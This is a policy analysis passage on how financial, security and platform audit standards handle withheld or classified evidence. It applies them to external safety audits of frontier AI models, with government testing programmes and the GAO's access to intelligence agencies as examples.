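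An error in the retailer's €8 million of stock would probably be material but not pervasive, in which case the auditor gives a qualified opinion. The auditor states that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter, and explains in a separate section what they could not obtain and why. ISA 705 prohibits the softer phrase "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. It includes a similar example, in which a company owns a stake in a foreign business and the auditor cannot see that business's financial information or speak to its managers or auditors.

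If the warehouse held €70 million of stock, the possible error would be pervasive, because the stock figure also affects costs, profit and tax. The auditor must then withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise issue a disclaimer, a statement that the auditor can give no opinion. A single gap in the evidence can be enough, as in the standard's example of an auditor who has no access to the managers or auditors of a joint venture that makes up over 90% of a group's net assets.

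Before withdrawing from an audit, the auditor must tell the board about any errors already found that would have affected the opinion, and may also have to inform regulators or the owners. An auditor who has nearly finished may instead complete what is possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then withdraw. Some auditors cannot withdraw, such as those the law appoints to audit public bodies.

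A disclaimer also changes the rest of the report. The auditor writes "we were engaged to audit" the accounts instead of "we have audited" them. The auditor must not give a clean opinion on individual parts of the same accounts, because that would contradict the disclaimer. They also must not discuss other key matters from the audit unless a law requires it, because discussing them could make the accounts look more credible than they are.

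Evidence can also be missing for reasons outside management's control. The standard gives the example of government authorities indefinitely seizing the accounting records of an important part of the business. Management cannot lift that restriction, so the auditor tries alternative procedures and, if they fail, qualifies the opinion or disclaims an opinion. The company is not at fault, but the auditor still may not give a clean opinion without the evidence. This is the nearest equivalent in accounting to classified evidence about an AI model.

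### Where the US rule differs

*AS 3105* (2017) is the corresponding standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It is stricter when the client causes the gap in evidence.

| Situation | ISA 705 | AS 3105 |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative procedure supplies enough evidence | Clean opinion | Clean opinion |
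| The client blocks evidence; the possible error is material but contained | Qualified opinion | Ordinarily a disclaimer, if the restriction significantly limits the audit |
| The client blocks evidence; the possible error is pervasive | Withdrawal or, failing that, a disclaimer | Ordinarily a disclaimer |
| Something outside the client's control removes the evidence | Qualified opinion or disclaimer, depending on the possible error | Qualified opinion or disclaimer, depending on how important the missing work was |

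If a listed American retailer barred its auditor from a stock count that mattered to the accounts, the auditor would probably give no opinion, even if the international standard would allow a qualified one. The American rule discourages clients from refusing evidence in the hope of receiving only a short "except for" paragraph. But because the rule makes the cause of the missing evidence more important, it also gives clients a reason to blame somebody else.

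The two standards have mostly the same wording. AS 3105 adds that the exception must concern the possible errors in the accounts, not the restriction on the auditor's work. Readers who see "except for the limitation on our audit" learn that the auditor could not check something, but not which figures might be wrong. The explanation must also appear in the auditor's report, because the auditor, not the client, is responsible for describing the scope of the audit.

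A US auditor who disclaims an opinion must not list the procedures performed, because a long list could overshadow the disclaimer. When an alternative procedure has filled the gap, the auditor need not mention the original problem, according to a footnote quoted in PCAOB's *AI 23* (here "AI" stands for auditing interpretation). Leaving the problem out is reasonable in accounting, where readers can assume that auditors broadly agree on which substitutes are good enough. Without that assurance, a reader of an AI audit would want to know about the substitution.

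### Certifiers who must ask before the audit starts

Both accounting standards deal mainly with gaps that appear during an audit. ISO/IEC 27006-1, which governs audits of the policies and routines a company uses to protect its information, requires the firms that certify companies' information security to find out about such gaps beforehand. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), was published in March 2024 and replaced the 2015 edition, which had been amended in 2020. The summary of changes in *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2025), from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, covers matters such as remote audits and audit time and does not mention withheld records.

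Hong Kong's accreditation service (HKAS) restates the rule as questions for certifiers of information security management systems in its *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025). Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client to report any relevant information that is too confidential or sensitive to show the auditors. The certifier then decides whether it can adequately audit the system without that information. If not, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the client grants suitable access.

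Suppose a bank refuses to release reports by the hackers it hired to test its defences. The certifier might conclude that other records show well enough how the bank finds and fixes weaknesses. Or it might refuse to start until the bank lets an auditor read the reports at the bank. Either way, the bank and the certifier have this disagreement before the bank has paid for most of the work and before anyone is waiting for a certificate.

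Certifiers of AI management systems have almost the same rule. They certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses, and must themselves meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006:2025. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the relevant clause of ISO/IEC 42006 in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The clause lists source code and raw data among the things a client might be unable to show, and requires the certifier and the client to agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information.

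The general rules for certifiers, which NABCB reproduces in the same checklist, also require a legally enforceable agreement with each client. Certifiers must require clients to arrange access to all processes, areas, records and personnel, which is broader than the Illinois Act's right to "materials".

However, the rule has weaknesses that would matter in a safety audit. It relies on the client to declare what it is withholding, so a client that keeps quiet about a damaging file may never have to discuss it. The certifier, whom the client pays, decides what "adequately" means. The certifier can also only go ahead or refuse to start, so a client gets either an ordinary certificate or none. The certificate does not have to list withheld records, and the certifier must keep most of what it learns confidential. A reader therefore can't tell whether the auditors saw everything or the certifier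 decided that they could manage without some of it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its models. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. A developer could hold one even if nobody outside the company has checked its claim that a model gives no real help with biological weapons.

### Information that auditors leave out of public reports

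US government auditors often see secret material that they cannot publish. They follow the Government Auditing Standards (the "Yellow Book"), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO released a new revision in 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *GAO Publishes 2024 Revisions to Government Auditing Standards*).

Under GAO's *Report Content*, an audit report should describe the nature of any confidential or sensitive information that the auditors omitted. GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* adds that the report should disclose the omission and the circumstances that make it necessary. For example, auditors might report that they left out details of weaknesses in a computer network because an agency had classified them.

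The auditors must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and revise the wording if readers might draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if three of five military sites pass an audit and the results for the two that fail are classified, a public report that describes only the three passes could mislead readers even if every sentence is accurate. The auditors may be unable to name the sites that failed, but they would have to word the report so that readers do not assume all five passed.

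The full findings can go into a separate report that is classified or restricted to certain readers. GAO tells auditors to check whether public records laws could affect who can see such a report, and to consider other ways of informing management and the board.

GAO's disclosure rule is relevant to AI audits mainly when evidence is redacted, since it doesn't help an auditor who never saw the evidence. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss after its work at Anthropic provides much of what GAO requires. But METR had to negotiate the right to disclose its redactions, whereas government auditors have a professional duty to disclose theirs.

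### Audits of very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is probably the closest existing model for a compulsory AI safety audit. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their conduct, including how they assess and reduce risks to the public, rather than their accounts. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 adds detailed rules on audit methods and a template for the report.

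Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their oral and written questions. The platform must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. A platform that breaks its obligations under the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The auditors' overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and none of these indicates missing evidence. If the auditors could not audit an element or could not reach an opinion, the report must explain the circumstances and the reasons. The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential information from it, but must send regulators the complete version and explain the removals.

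A negative DSA opinion means that the auditor found a failure to comply, while an unaudited element means that the auditor could not tell. A count of negative opinions would therefore reveal little about how often platforms refused access. To find that out, a reader would have to check the explanation for each unaudited element. AS 3105 similarly requires an auditor who believes that a company's accounts are wrong to say so, and does not allow a disclaimer instead.

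### How much of this carries over to AI

A developer and an auditor could adopt some of the procedure in ISA 705 by contract, without any new law. The auditor would agree to take every serious refusal to the board, try alternative procedures and describe any gap that remains. This arrangement would cost little, and a board that hears of a refusal may well overrule it. It would work less well in a company whose directors also manage it.

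The final decision, whether to qualify a conclusion or disclaim one, is harder to transfer to AI audits. Financial auditors can judge whether a gap is pervasive partly by comparing the missing item with total assets or profit, but there is no equivalent total for the risk from an AI model. A missing biological weapons test might be one page in a file of thousands and still matter more than the rest. The part of the definition of "pervasive" about what is fundamental to readers' understanding transfers better than the part about proportions, but it depends on judgement. Until AI auditing has settled criteria, a developer can look for an auditor who will qualify a conclusion where others would disclaim.

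It also isn't obvious that an AI audit should have one overall conclusion. Company accounts form a connected whole, which is why the accounting standards forbid clean opinions on selected parts alongside a disclaimer. Safety claims are less connected. An auditor who never saw the biological weapons results may still have good evidence that the model's weights are well protected, and readers would lose that finding if the auditor disclaimed everything. On the other hand, PCAOB worries that partial opinions overshadow a disclaimer, and that worry applies just as much here. A developer with four clean conclusions and one disclaimer would probably advertise the four. The DSA's practice of reaching a conclusion on each obligation seems a better fit for AI than a single opinion, as long as the gaps are as prominent as the successes. (A later section sets out what such a report could look like.)

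The bigger difference is that refusing evidence has more serious consequences for a financial audit client than for most AI developers. Financial auditors usually have legal backing. In Britain, for example, the Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor the right to see its books at any time and to demand explanations from its officers and employees. Investors and lenders also expect a clean opinion, so even a qualified one can be expensive. Most AI developers face neither pressure. If an auditor threatens to disclaim an opinion, a developer whose audit is voluntary can end the engagement and publish its own report. Even the Illinois Act does not settle whether an audit that ends in a disclaimer counts.

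Withdrawing from an audit makes less sense for an AI auditor than for a financial auditor. When a financial auditor resigns, regulators or shareholders may have to be told why, but an AI auditor who resigns may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and the public might never learn that anything went wrong. A published disclaimer would usually tell readers more, if the contract lets the auditor publish one.

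AI auditors would also have to decide how much the reason for missing evidence should matter. The American rule on client refusals would strongly deter developers from withholding evidence. But if evidence withheld by the developer led to a disclaimer and evidence withheld by a government led only to a qualification, developers would have a reason to describe more of their files as classified. The international approach is safer here because the auditor's conclusion depends mainly on what could be wrong. The reason evidence is missing still affects how far the auditor trusts the developer's other statements.

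Under AS 3105, an auditor with a narrow assignment does not have a scope limitation if the client provides everything the assignment needs. METR's assignment on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is narrow in this sense. If METR sees all it needs about that run, its evidence is complete, but readers should not take its findings to cover OpenAI's other models. Under GAO's rule for such cases, the report should state that certain issues were outside the audit if readers could assume it had broader objectives.

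The other distinction is between evidence that someone withheld and evidence that does not exist yet. Nobody can know today whether criminals will find a new way around a model's safeguards next year. Under AS 3105, this uncertainty does not by itself prevent a clean opinion, provided the evidence available now supports what management has said about it. But if evidence exists, or once did, and the auditor cannot get it because management restricted it or had a policy of deleting old records, that is a scope limitation. The science of evaluation is immature, as AI developers and their auditors often write, but that does not explain why an auditor couldn't see the logs of a test the company ran in March.

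## What do governments hold in secret about frontier models, and can an auditor rely on their word?

Governments hold the results of tests that their scientists and security agencies run on frontier models, and records of how soldiers and intelligence officers use the models on classified networks. The public knows roughly which agencies do this work, but very little about what they have found. This secrecy is becoming an urgent problem for auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies behind the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Some of the claims those auditors check will depend on government findings. A short official statement that a model passed a secret test can support a narrow claim, but it fails most of the conditions that financial auditors apply before they rely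 on someone else's work.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified "benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

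The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before publication. The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

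Developers can decline to join the framework, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Once a model is on sale, the agency could presumably test it like any other customer. The government may therefore hold a classified assessment of a model whose developer never joined, and the developer may not know about it. The order tells agencies to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that developers without security clearances may not learn how their own models scored. A developer could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it doesn't have its NSA results.

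The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish results or even reveal that a model went through the process. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, but another company could submit a model without disclosing it.

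A lawsuit has revealed little so far. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the suit the nonprofit filed on 1 September, which seeks the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. The first release was 132 pages long, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance redacted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined in early November to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

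Some secrecy about the benchmark is easy to justify, since Hickok accepts that publishing it would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. But the government could disclose the threshold without disclosing the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites the precedent of export controls, under which the US published limits such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods classified. An auditor could then at least tell readers what it means for a model to fall below the threshold.

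The intelligence agencies' role has grown since the summer. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would give the government a record of incidents that any safety auditor would want to read, though auditors would still need a separate right to read it.

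### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. But they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so publication was always discretionary.

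For a while the centre published reports on its tests. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These reports described the tasks and gave scores, so an outsider could judge the method and repeat some of the work.

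Publishing information about government tests of AI models became harder in 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the department's website within a week. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that in June administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order. The same people said that the centre was still testing models internally.

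It had not resumed publishing by November. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre, by then renamed again, had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or mute findings, while others think it might bring the centre more money and influence. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a result. An auditor would still want to know who approves the centre's conclusions before relying on them.

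Some of the centre's findings might reach the public through developers' reports, but few seem to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have found things that the companies could not or did not publish. Readers can't tell which, but an auditor could ask the developer for all its correspondence with the centre.

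### Nuclear testing

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk that a developer can't assess alone. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's warheads, has tested Anthropic's models under a partnership that began in February 2024. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stated that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own. It did not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the company did not have the detailed evidence for its own safety claim.

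An auditor can't easily fill this gap by running new tests. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret as soon as it is created, even if a private person works it out. Without a clearance, the auditor would have no lawful way to get the correct answers needed to grade the model, and a correct answer from the model could itself be secret.

Anthropic and the NNSA have published results for one safeguard, a classifier they built together and announced in August 2025. This program sorts conversations to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as questions about reactor physics or medicine. In preliminary testing on invented conversations, it sorted 96% correctly. An auditor could examine that figure fairly well because Anthropic was able to handle the test data. But the figure doesn't indicate how much the model could help a weapons builder whose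 questions got past the classifier. The unpublished tests are meant to establish that.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) currently publishes far more than the American agencies, but it also holds results back. When it released its first findings, in May 2024, it identified the five models it had tested by colour instead of name. Readers could see how the models scored on chemistry, biology and hacking questions, but could not match a score to a product. The institute has since published many results about named models. It still keeps some of its methods confidential so that developers can't train for the test, and it withholds details that bear on national security.

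AISI tells developers more than it tells the public, so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. An auditor with good access to a developer may therefore be able to read what AISI sent. This is less often possible with the NNSA's evidence, much of which the developer never receives. The auditor should still ask AISI whether the developer's copy is complete.

AISI's early access depends on decisions by the US government as well as by the companies. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this but had no reply when it published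 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended the practice to Politico as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The request seems to have been for a delay, not a permanent ban. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which would fit with a delay. He also wrote that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled out the institute.

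Government findings may therefore cover one model in a family and not the next. If OpenAI relied on AISI's work on Astra to support a claim about Luna, an auditor would need evidence that the two models are alike in the relevant respect. The lack of an AISI report on Luna would not suggest that the institute had found anything wrong, since the reason could be diplomatic.

The auditor also loses a check on the American results. Two agencies that test the same model separately can expose each other's mistakes, and a public British report is some check on a secret American one. If American officials decide when the British may start, there may be no second opinion when the developer decides whether to release the model. Developers often give government testers versions with fewer safeguards. AISI can still test the public version later, but that won't show what the model can do without those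 safeguards. Even when both governments test the model, the auditor should find out whether they shared tasks or results, because two agencies that used the same flawed test would count as little more than one source.

### Models on classified networks

Governments also hold evidence as customers. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also requires the models the agencies adopt to be reliable, controllable and lawful in operation. The agencies will hold most of the evidence about whether the models meet these requirements.

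A dispute in early 2026 suggested that a developer may see little of how a government uses its model. Anthropic's model Claude was running on classified US military networks, partly through the defence software company Palantir. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used it in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude was used in any specific operation. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

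The most useful evidence for an auditor came from that lawsuit. Government lawyers had raised the possibility that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations. An Anthropic executive said in a sworn declaration, which Wired reported in March, that the company could not switch off or alter a model running inside the military's systems, and could not see what military users typed into it. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, because it was answering that accusation. But the executive made the statement under oath, and it fits how closed networks work, because a system cut off from the internet can't send logs back to the company that built it.

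Other arrangements may let a developer see more. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It announced that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate the safety software, and that cleared OpenAI staff would be involved. If so, some OpenAI employees may be able to see classified use. They still could not lawfully describe it to an auditor who lacks a clearance, and OpenAI's announcement did not establish how much of the traffic they can read.

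An auditor should be careful with any claim about all of a developer's customers. Suppose Anthropic claims that nobody uses Claude to direct fully autonomous weapons. The auditor can read the unclassified parts of the military's contract to confirm that it forbids this, and can interview the staff who negotiated it. But if Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, then when it says the military complies, it is only repeating what the military has told it.

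The auditor also cannot assume that the classified product behaves like the public one. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, refuse less often when users give them classified material. The change makes sense for an intelligence analyst, but it means that an auditor learns little about Claude Gov by testing the public Claude's refusals.

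### When auditors may rely on other people's work

Financial auditors often rely on other people's work, and two IAASB standards govern how they do it. ISA 600 covers groups of companies, where the parent company's auditor uses the work of the subsidiaries' auditors. ISA 620 covers experts in other fields, such as a geologist who estimates how much gold is left in a mine. In both cases, the auditor who signs the final report remains fully responsible for its conclusion. An auditor who accepts the geologist's figure without checking her work is not excused if the figure is wrong.

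Neither standard fits a government tester exactly. ISA 620 covers experts whom the auditor hires or employs, and a government tester such as the NSA doesn't work for OpenAI's auditor. A tester who worked with the developer before the auditor arrived is closer to what ISA 500 calls a "management's expert", a specialist whose work the company used. But an auditor must ask much the same questions about all such people, and those questions can be summarized as four conditions.

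The first is competence, which includes having enough time and resources as well as skill. The second is independence. Under ISA 600, if a subsidiary's auditor is not independent, the parent's auditor must get the evidence without them and cannot fix the problem by supervising them more closely. ISA 620 is more flexible about experts and requires the auditor to ask about interests and relationships that could bias an expert.

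The auditor must also know the method. ISA 620 requires the auditor to understand the expert's field well enough to judge whether the assumptions and methods are reasonable, and to check the data if the result depends heavily on it. With the gold mine, the auditor might ask how many holes the geologist drilled and what gold price she assumed. Finally, the auditor needs access to enough of the work to judge it. A parent company's auditor may direct a subsidiary's auditor and read their files. If an expert's work is inadequate, the auditor must agree on further work with the expert or find other evidence.

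### Testing a one-paragraph pass

Suppose the NSA gives a developer this statement to publish: "We assessed Model X under Executive Order 14409. It did not meet the threshold for a covered frontier model. Details of the assessment are classified." The developer puts it in the model's system card under the heading "Passed US government security testing", and an auditor has to decide how far to rely on the statement.

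| Condition | What the auditor would ask | What the statement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Who ran the tests, for how long, and with how much computing power? | The agency's name and reputation |
| Independence | Who approved the wording, and what did they want to happen to the model? | Nothing |
| Known method | Which version, which tasks, what threshold, and were the safeguards on? | The order's subject, which is hacking |
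| Access to the work | Can the auditor read the results or question the testers? | Nothing |

Competence is the easiest condition to accept. The NSA has some of the world's best hackers, and few auditors know as much about how foreign states attack computer networks. But getting a model to show its full ability is a separate skill, and testers who do it badly will underestimate the model. Semafor's *View* argues that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order doesn't make clear what resources will be available to build the benchmark.

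The method is a bigger problem, because the heading "passed" has no settled meaning. The order creates a threshold for choosing which models need closer attention, but doesn't define a safe model. A model just below the threshold could still be good at hacking, and the threshold could change from one model to the next without the public knowing. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so the statement is no evidence about biological weapons or about whether the model obeys its operators. An auditor should at least object to the heading.

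A real statement has the same weakness. CNA reported that, after meeting on 3 December, White House officials and the Accord companies repeated the government's assessment that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may well be right, but a bank could still have good reason to worry, because the assessment would be true even if the threat was to a few important systems or took two years to develop.

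Under the accounting standards, the imagined statement would not be enough to conclude that Model X is poor at hacking. It could support the narrower claim that the NSA reached a certain decision, provided the auditor got the statement directly from the agency or confirmed it there. A developer who says "government testers found no serious risk" is reporting the testers' conclusion. Companies can easily go from that to claiming that the model poses no serious risk, and an audit report should distinguish the two claims.

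### How much weight the government's word deserves

The argument for relying on governments is strongest where they know things that nobody else is allowed to know. Only someone with access to weapons secrets can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct. Intelligence agencies also know which attacks hostile states are attempting, and can test for those instead of the ones in the public literature. An auditor who refused to rely on such agencies at all would have to rely on weaker tests by less qualified people.

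Government testers may also be more independent than auditors in one narrow sense. A developer chooses and pays its auditor, even under the Illinois law, but it doesn't pay the NNSA or AISI and can't replace them with a more lenient agency.

But a government has its own interests. The executive order aims to protect America's "global AI dominance", and NSPM-11 makes the security agencies eager customers for the models that the NSA assesses. An agency that wants to use a model for its own hacking may be reluctant to report that the model is too dangerous to sell. Officials could also be biased against a model. Anthropic had to take its leading models offline for 19 days this summer under an export control order. Transformer describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on it. After the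 quarrel over military use, an auditor could reasonably wonder whether an official criticism of Claude was purely technical.

Nobody has shown that these interests distorted a test result, but an outsider could not detect it if they had. An auditor can't rerun a classified test. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, whose staff might have checked the work on the public's behalf. Some other fields do give cleared outsiders this job, as the next section describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting claims about AI on "institutional faith".

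Selective disclosure may be a more common problem than biased testing. Since neither side has to reveal that a test took place, a developer can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. De Mooy expects the government to let companies announce that their models "successfully completed" the 30-day review, but a model could complete the review and still do terribly in it. An auditor can partly guard against selective disclosure by asking the developer to list every government test of its models since a given date, including tests whose results the developer cannot share. The list would still omit any tests the government ran without telling the developer.

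On balance, an official pass deserves less weight than an official warning. If an agency warns that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the auditor can often check for the problem directly and learn fairly soon whether the warning was justified. A pass doesn't identify a specific problem to check, so the auditor has to trust that competent people searched thoroughly and found nothing. The government has classified the evidence that would show how thorough the search was.

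Governments could make their statements much more useful without revealing secrets. De Mooy argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, not the existence, length or outcome of a review. An agency could also name the exact model version it tested, give the dates, describe the threshold in general terms, and say whether the safeguards were on and who approved the statement. The auditor still could not check the result, but would know which claim the result supports and could compare it with other evidence.

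How much an auditor needs the government's word also depends on the claim. For hacking, the auditor can use public benchmarks and private testing firms to test the model independently, and treat the NSA's view as corroboration. For nuclear weapons, an auditor without a clearance has almost no other way to check the claim. They can check that the NNSA tested this version of the model, that the developer acted on its guidance and that the nuclear classifier is switched on. The claim that the model gives no real help to a weapons builder would still depend on the NNSA alone, and the auditor should not present it as verified by the audit.

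## How do auditors and inspectors elsewhere get to see secret evidence?

Outsiders in some fields can read secret evidence, but a security clearance alone has seldom been enough to get them access. The CIA turned away auditors from the GAO, which works for Congress, even though they held high-level clearances. China kept American inspectors away from its audit firms, but let them in within two years after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. Access seems to depend less on clearance than on whether the holder of the evidence faces consequences for refusing and whether someone else settles the dispute.

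### The GAO and the intelligence agencies

A federal law, *Availability of information and inspection of records* (31 U.S.C. 716), gives the GAO a broad right to see federal records. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, can send the agency's head a written request. The agency then has 20 days to describe the record it is withholding and explain why. If the GAO still can't inspect it, the comptroller general can report the refusal to the president and Congress, among others, and 20 days later can sue for the record in federal court. An official who ignores the court's order risks punishment for contempt.

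The GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It also cannot sue if a statute specifically exempts the record, or if the president or the budget director certifies that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Hinton (2001) told Congress in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities* that these exceptions only stop the GAO from compelling production and leave its basic right of access intact. The GAO can therefore be entitled to a CIA record but unable to force the agency to provide it.

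In 1959 the GAO began reviewing how well the CIA's programmes worked, under restrictions set by the CIA's director. By 1961 the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, had concluded that the restrictions left too little access for effective reviews, and in 1962 the GAO withdrew from all its audits of the CIA. ISA 705 likewise tells auditors to withdraw if they can when a client blocks evidence and the possible error is pervasive. But the CIA, unlike such a client, didn't need a clean opinion from its auditor, and nearly 40 years later the GAO had not resumed the audits.

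Hinton's testimony is also the best evidence that clearance was not the obstacle. Many GAO staff had the clearances they needed to read intelligence, and the CIA's refusals did not depend on how highly classified the material was. The CIA helped when the auditors wanted its expertise and refused when it thought they were checking up on it. CIA officials met the auditors within two weeks when the GAO asked for a view on chemical and biological threats to Americans overseas, but the GAO got no answer when it asked how many classified computer systems the CIA had. In a review of disciplinary actions, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency opened their personnel files, while the CIA showed the auditors only its regulations. During a review of missile threat estimates, officials in three other departments told the GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate.

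The computer question led to a House hearing in July 2001. The CIA's director declined to attend, according to Government Executive's *House panel steamed at CIA’s lack of cooperation* (2001). The CIA held that only the two congressional intelligence committees may oversee it. The Justice Department had taken a similar view of intelligence information in a 1988 opinion, which the GAO disputes.

Congress tried to settle the matter in 2010, but it left the details to the intelligence agencies' own coordinator. The U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* requires the Director of National Intelligence to issue a directive on the GAO's access, in consultation with the comptroller general. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 114, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011). (ODNI is the director's office.)

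The directive bars agencies from refusing the GAO access categorically. An agency that won't release the specific information must look for another way to meet the request, and it must give written reasons for a refusal. In return, the GAO names the people who will read the material, verifies their clearances and stores anything it keeps in accredited secure facilities.

But the directive generally bars the GAO from seeing information that belongs to the intelligence committees when it is reviewing "core" intelligence work. That work covers collection, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding, and an agency might well argue that it also covers secret tests of AI models. The head of each agency decides which of the agency's information the GAO may see. If the two sides disagree, the request goes to a more senior official in the same agency, and no outsider decides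 the dispute.

Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who campaigns for more oversight, argues that what remains for the GAO is "basically nothing". McClanahan (2022), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, describes a CIA regulation that applies even when an intelligence committee has asked the GAO to do the work. The CIA sends the restricted information straight to the committee and leaves it out of its reply to the GAO, so the auditors don't get the documents the committee wanted them to analyse.

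His "nothing" is an exaggeration. The GAO has since examined the agencies' facilities and contract management, and *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the GAO's work on contractors as part of a revived oversight role. But in answer to a congressman's question in 2018, the comptroller general said the GAO needed more support from Congress to deal with the intelligence agencies.

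The GAO publishes its unclassified reports and a running record of what the agencies did about them, while other reports stay classified. In May 2025 the GAO had 14 priority recommendations open with ODNI. By the following summer ODNI had carried out one of them, according to GAO (2026). For 37 open recommendations, the GAO could not say whether ODNI agreed.

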